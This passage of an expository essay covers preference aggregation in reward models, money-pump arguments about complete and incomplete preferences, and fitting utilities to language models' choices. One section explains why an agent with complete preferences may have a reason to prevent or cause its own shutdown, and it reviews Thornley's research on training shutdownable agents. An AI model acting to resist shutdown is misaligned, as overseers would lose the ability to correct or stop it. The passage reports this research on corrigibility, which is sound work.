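Choosing the criteria can also involve voting. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several language models each write a checklist for the same question, and another model merges the checklists, keeping only items that a majority included. A criterion that only one model listed gets no weight, however important it is.

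### One reward for many people

A reward model usually learns from thousands of annotators who disagree, so fitting it also combines their preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that it does so by a voting rule called the Borda count, at least if the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher reward means a larger predicted share of wins, so the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons gets the highest reward, as under the Borda count. In the same analysis, DPO follows the same rule, while Nash learning corresponds to maximal lotteries.

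The result can be worse if the developer draws some pairs more often than others. In the 70% cycle, if nobody ever compared A with C, the reward model would fit the remaining comparisons perfectly by scoring A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C. It would then predict that 84% of people prefer A to C, when 70% actually prefer C.

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss of average utility by distortion, as for voting methods. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry formula of their own:

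P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−k(u(A) − u(B)))

When k is large, people reliably pick the answer that is better for them, which hides how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60% of users give A a utility of 0.6 and B 0.5, while the other 40% give A 0 and B 1. The average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. If k is 10, the first group often chooses B by mistake, so A wins only 44% of comparisons and training favours B. If k is 50, the first group almost always chooses A, so A wins 60% of comparisons and every method based on them favours A, despite its lower average utility.

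For large k, the bounds are roughly as follows:

| Method | Any policy allowed | Policy must stay near the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model or DPO | at least k, at most proportional to k² | at least exponential in k, and unlimited for some ways of drawing pairs |
| Nash learning | k/2 | k/2 |

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less than about k/2. At k = 5, where someone picks the best possible answer over the worst 99.3% of the time, the exact limit is 2.5. At k = 1, the limit is only 1.08. These are worst cases, so they show which method is safer but give little indication of how much an ordinary chatbot loses. They also assume that different people's utilities can be added.

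A chatbot can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving different people different answers. If half the users want A and half want B, any policy that treats everyone alike satisfies half of them on average, but a chatbot that knows each user's group can satisfy them all. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that extends the guarantee for Nash learning to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In a test using real people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the algorithm's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

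### Weights that nobody chose

Preferences can also combine without any central reward model. Several organisations might each train a model on their own annotators' comparisons while keeping it close to the others' current models. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, worked out what such a group converges to. If each agent has a fixed reward, all of them end up giving the answer with the highest weighted sum of rewards. An agent's weight is:

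weight = influence / caution

An agent's influence is its long-run share of the network's attention, which is large when widely observed agents observe it. Its caution is its own β, the penalty for moving away from the models it observes. In a test with three language models trained on different attributes of human ratings, the group reached the answer the formula predicts.

Vojnović gives an example with three equally cautious agents. The central agent has an influence of 1/4, and the other two have 3/8 each. The central agent's reward is 6 higher for answer X than for answer Y, and each of the others has a reward 1 higher for Y than for X. Weighted by influence, X gets 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and Y gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so X wins. If the agents instead judge their answers by how often they beat the group's current answers, a strong preference can count for no more than a certain win. The central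 agent then adds at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for X, the others add 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 for Y, and Y wins.

Under the first rule, the engineers who train the central model could change the outcome without changing anyone's preferences. If they doubled its β, perhaps only to make training more stable, X and Y would tie at 0.75 each. Any further increase would switch the whole network to Y.

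## Whether gaps in a ranking must be filled

So far, people have used numbers to fill gaps in a ranking because they wanted a quick comparison, a workable search or a trainable reward. Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that a capable agent would fill its own gaps, because an agent without a complete ranking can be led through trades that leave it worse off. If they are right, an agent built with incomplete preferences would tend to start maximising a utility function, whatever its designer intended.

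### Telling a gap from a tie

A small improvement to one of two options can show whether they are tied or have a gap between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg (A) and their long-lost wedding album (B). The person prefers the egg with a dollar added (A+) to A but still has no preference between A+ and B, so there is a gap between A and B rather than a tie. A single choice between A and B wouldn't show this, because the person might toss a coin whether there was a tie or a gap.

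The test assumes that ties are transitive. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. Their answers have the same pattern as those about the egg and the album, although they would call both close pairs ties. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which such a test reveals incompleteness, and concludes that the pattern need not be a problem for rational choice.

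### Trading down in two steps

An agent with this gap can lose a dollar as follows:

1. It has A+, and someone offers it B in exchange. It has no preference between them, so it may accept.
2. It now has B, and the same person offers it A. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.
3. It now has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both.

Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. If the agent had ranked A and B as tied, it would have preferred A+ to B and refused the first trade.

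Circular preferences allow a more powerful pump because the agent prefers the new item at every step. With a gap in the ranking, the agent can refuse either trade without going against any preference. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that this also makes the pump a poor scheme for a swindler. The agent may stop after the first trade, and the swindler has then simply exchanged an album for an egg and a dollar.

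Gustafsson thinks a rational agent would refuse the first trade, because accepting it could lead to A, which is worse than A+, or to B, which is no better than A+.

### When caution costs a dollar

This caution makes a stronger pump possible. Suppose the agent has the egg and knows it will receive up to four offers, one at a time. Accepting any offer ends the game. The egg and the album stay unranked even if one of them comes with a loss of a dollar or two.

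| Offer | Result of accepting | What a cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | egg, minus $1 | accepts, because refusing could lead to the egg minus $2 (worse) or the album (no better) |
| 2 | egg, minus $2 | either, because refusing leads to the album, which it can't rank against this |
| 3 | album | accepts, because refusing could lead to the album minus $1 (worse) or the egg (no better) |
| 4 | album, minus $1 | either, because refusing means keeping the egg, which it can't rank against this |

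The agent works backwards from the fourth offer and finds that it should accept the first. Unlike the two-step pump, this one forces the agent to pay a dollar to keep an egg that it could have kept for free by refusing all four offers.

This is probably the strongest argument for completeness. The swindler knows nothing that the agent doesn't know, and the agent thinks ahead at every step. Gustafsson adds that it doesn't matter how rarely anyone meets such a swindler, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on luck. Completeness also doesn't require an agent to store a ranking of every possible pair, just as a calculator doesn't store every sum. The agent only needs a procedure for ranking two options when it compares them.

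However, the argument has ten premises. The most important one here is that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach, not on options it has already turned down. The fourth row of the table relies on this premise, because an agent that reaches the fourth offer has just turned down the chance to get the album for free, and the argument still allows it to buy the album for a dollar.

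### Gains that a cautious agent misses

An agent could also protect itself by refusing every trade that it doesn't strictly prefer. It would then keep A+ in the two-step pump, but it could miss out on improvements. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, illustrate this with two people who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

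| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank anchovy against either topping. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would be happier with pepperoni.

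Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which John and David each give up a veto. Suppose over a year they could swap mushroom for anchovy on 10 evenings, and anchovy for pepperoni on 20 others. If both give up their vetoes completely, John gains 30 points and David gains nothing. If David gives his up only when a coin lands heads, each has an expected gain of 10 points. In expectation, ten mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings and the number of anchovy evenings stays the same.

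The same reasoning applies to any agent that prefers A+ to A and ranks neither against B. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such an agent has an incentive to commit in advance to a more complete ranking. They offer this as an intuitive argument and list several of its weaknesses. For example, David and John must agree about which offers are likely, and they plan far ahead when they sign the contract but not at all when they trade.

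That second weakness matters a good deal. If David and John knew they would be offered pepperoni after anchovy, they could plan to accept both and wouldn't need to rank anchovy against anything. The contract helps most when they don't know which offers will come.

### Remembering what one turned down

Researchers who expect capable agents to maximise expected utility often cite "coherence theorems" as proof. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none establishes the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem includes completeness among its conditions and does not involve exploitation, and Savage's theorem is similar. The complete class theorem does concern policies that do worse than another in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete preferences. That leaves money pumps, which are arguments with disputable premises. The argument for completeness is especially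 important because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions of expected utility theory assume it.

Thornley then proposes that agents with gaps never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. In the two-step pump, an agent that has exchanged A+ for B refuses A and keeps the album. In the four-offer pump, an agent that has refused to pay $1 won't pay $2, and one that has refused the free album won't pay $1 for it. An agent that refuses the first offer can then end up only with the egg or the album, without paying for either, so the cautious agent no longer has a reason to pay.

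An agent that follows the policy never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it thinks ahead. Suppose it has turned down A+ and must now choose between A and another option, C. The policy rules out A, so the agent must take C. Taking C would go against its preferences only if C were worse than A. But both options would then be worse than A+, so an agent that thought ahead would have kept A+.

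So the agent has to remember rejected options, but among those it can rank against each other, it only needs to remember the best. If it forgets that it turned down A+, the two-step pump works again. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a similar objection to the pumps for circular preferences. Gustafsson would reply that a rejected option is no longer available and so shouldn't matter. A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute about rationality, because a program can keep a list of rejected options and check it before every trade.

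The policy is also less demanding than the resolute choice some quantile maximisers need, because it only restricts choices that the agent's preferences leave open. A resolute agent may have to pass up an option it now ranks higher.

Foresight is harder to guarantee. If the agent exchanges A+ for B, and someone then unexpectedly takes B away and leaves the agent a choice between A and nothing, it ends up with A, although it could have kept A+. But an agent with complete preferences can be unlucky in the same way if it doesn't know what is coming.

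Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends the idea to whole plans. The agent may follow any plan that no other available plan beats, as long as no other plan beat it at an earlier step either. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when outcomes depend on chance. The proofs replace transitivity with the weaker condition that no circle of "at least as good as" judgements may contain a strict preference. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that this condition is enough for rational preferences.

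### Whether the gaps close anyway

An agent that has exchanged A+ for B (the album) will refuse to exchange B for A (the egg), just as if it preferred the album. In a discussion of Petersen's results, Wentworth objected that the agent in effect picks a complete ranking when it picks a plan at the start, and acts on that ranking from then on. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a preference. If the agent faces the same options again from the beginning, it may well choose the egg.

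Each of them is right about a different question. Within one run, an observer can predict the agent's remaining choices from a complete ranking. Across fresh runs, no single ranking will do. Suppose that an agent with a gap tosses a coin whenever it has no preference:

| Fresh choice | Agent with a gap | Agent for which A+ and B tie |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | A+ every time | A+ every time |
| A+ or B | each half the time | each half the time |
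| A or B | each half the time | B every time |

Long sequences are more of a problem, because each rejected option restricts later choices. Suppose the agent turns down the egg with $10 in favour of the album. It will then refuse to exchange the album for the egg with less than $10. If a later swindler offers the egg with $20 and the agent turns that down too, it will refuse the egg with anything less than $20.

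Petersen proves limits on this effect. If no new options appear along the way, the gaps don't close at all. New options may close some gaps, but if all the options can be sorted into groups so that the agent can rank any two options in the same group but can't rank options from different groups, the number of options it can choose freely among never drops below the number of groups. For example, if eggs form one group and albums another, the agent can always choose freely between the best egg and the best album.

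However, this sorting is possible only if no improvement closes the gap. Most people who can't rank the egg against the album would take the egg if it came with a million dollars. They can rank that offer against both the plain egg and the album, so the sorting would have to put all three in one group, even though they can't rank the plain egg against the album. Many everyday gaps therefore fall outside the limit for new options.

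### A set of utilities that must agree

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that people can always say which of two things they prefer. They suggested that utility without completeness would have several dimensions, but didn't work out the details. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, did. They drop completeness, keep independence and slightly strengthen continuity. A preference order over gambles then meets these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that:

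p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

Here E_p(u) is the average utility of gamble p. (The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes and many infinite ones.) For the egg and the album, two functions might be enough:

| Outcome | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Egg | 6 | 3 |
| Egg and a dollar | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Album | 4 | 8 |

Both functions rank the egg with the dollar above the plain egg, but they rank the album differently against the eggs, which leaves a gap. Gambles show how wide the gap is. The album for certain is better than a 60% chance of the egg, since it scores 4 against 3.6 on u₁ and 8 against 1.8 on u₂. Once the chance of the egg exceeds two thirds, the two can't be ranked. At 90%, for example, the gamble scores higher on u₁, by 5.4 to 4, but still lower on u₂. A person with complete preferences could name one exact chance of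 the album that is as good as the egg for certain. A person with these two functions could say only that the egg is better when the chance of the album is 3/8 or lower, and couldn't rank the two when it is higher.

Numeric utilities therefore return in one sense, because an agent that ranks gambles and accepts independence and continuity behaves as if it consulted interval utilities, even if it leaves many pairs unranked. But the agent's set of utility functions contains no trade-off weight between u₁ and u₂. Multiplying u₁ by 3 or adding the sum of the two functions to the set leaves all the agent's preferences unchanged. Choosing by the sum alone would require a common scale for the two functions, just as adding two customers' utilities does.

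A 2002 draft of the paper proves that, under the same conditions, there is always a single utility function that matches all the agent's strict preferences and ties. An agent that maximises this function will never choose an option when it strictly prefers another available one. But like any single utility function, it doesn't show the gaps in the agent's ranking, and maximising it selects only some of the options that the agent's preferences allow.

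The set also explains why Wentworth's description fits a single run. If an agent with these two utilities has finitely many plans and can randomise among them, any plan that no other plan or mixture beats maximises some weighted sum of u₁ and u₂. When the agent chooses such a plan, an observer can always find weights that fit the choice, although the agent never used any, and different weights may fit its next run.

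### Training an agent to keep a gap

Thornley is interested in gaps because they could help in building an agent that lets people shut it down. An agent with complete preferences might be exactly indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one, but any small improvement to one of them would make the agent prefer it, giving the agent a reason to prevent or cause the shutdown. If the agent's ranking has a gap between the two instead, a small improvement to one doesn't create a preference. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length.

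In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The agent plays a series of runs in the same grid and earns less for a run length it has already chosen often in that series. Suppose there are two lengths and the discount is 0.9. After two long runs, a third long run earns 0.9 times the basic reward, and a short one earns about 1.11 times. The basic reward is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of that length, so extra coins on long runs don't make them more attractive.

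The agent can't tell which run of the series it is in, so its best policy is to choose each length equally often and collect as many coins as it can whichever length it chooses. The trained agents learned to do this fairly well. They keep randomising even when one length offers more coins, so their behaviour passes a version of the small-improvement test. But the grids are tiny, and the designers produced the gap with a carefully constructed numeric reward.

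As Petersen accepts, a gap between run lengths isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, because an agent that is free to choose either length might still press the button. Thornley's proposal therefore adds rules for choosing under uncertainty. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with preferences of this kind maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the chances of each run length. The gap applies only to run length, and ordinary interval utilities govern everything else.

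### Utilities fitted to language models

Language models' preferences might also become more complete without anyone intending it. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often each outcome won. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select the most informative ones.

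They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with a spread σ, and fitted these numbers to the choices:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this formula gives each outcome its own spread.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, while random answers would produce 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed similar across seven languages and several wordings of the question.

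This is good evidence that the choices have a stable order, but much weaker evidence that the models have no gaps, because the prompt has no option for outcomes that can't be ranked. Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how confidently a model chooses. A tie and a gap both lead to a 50% split, and so does always picking whichever option comes first.

The fitted model can even represent a gap as a noisy utility for one option. Suppose the means are 1 for A+, 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and the spreads are 0.3 for A+ and A but 5 for B. The formula then predicts that A+ beats A 99% of the time, while B beats A+ in 46% of comparisons and A in 54%. A gap would produce almost exactly this pattern. To calculate accuracy, the researchers also turned each percentage into a win or loss. With these figures, A+ would beat B and B would beat A, so the gap would look like a complete ranking without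 cycles.

Researchers could use the same setup to look for gaps. They could ask a model to compare B with A and with A+, each in a fresh conversation, and allow "I can't say" as an answer. If the model gave that answer both times but reliably preferred A+ to A, this would show a gap in its ranking that the forced choices hide.

Forced choices also produce exchange rates between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving different numbers of lives, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny this preference if asked directly. Such exchange rates can exaggerate a slight bias. If a is 0.1 for both countries, b differs by 0.23 and each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the exchange rate is about ten to one. Yet when the numbers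 of lives are equal, the model would choose the favoured country only about 56% of the time.

Some gaps may also be worth keeping because the values behind them have no common measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that utility functions neglect this possibility, and that rational agents don't have to maximise expected utility. The paper proposes aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, instead of with a person's preferences. Such an assistant could let the album's owner choose between the egg and the album.
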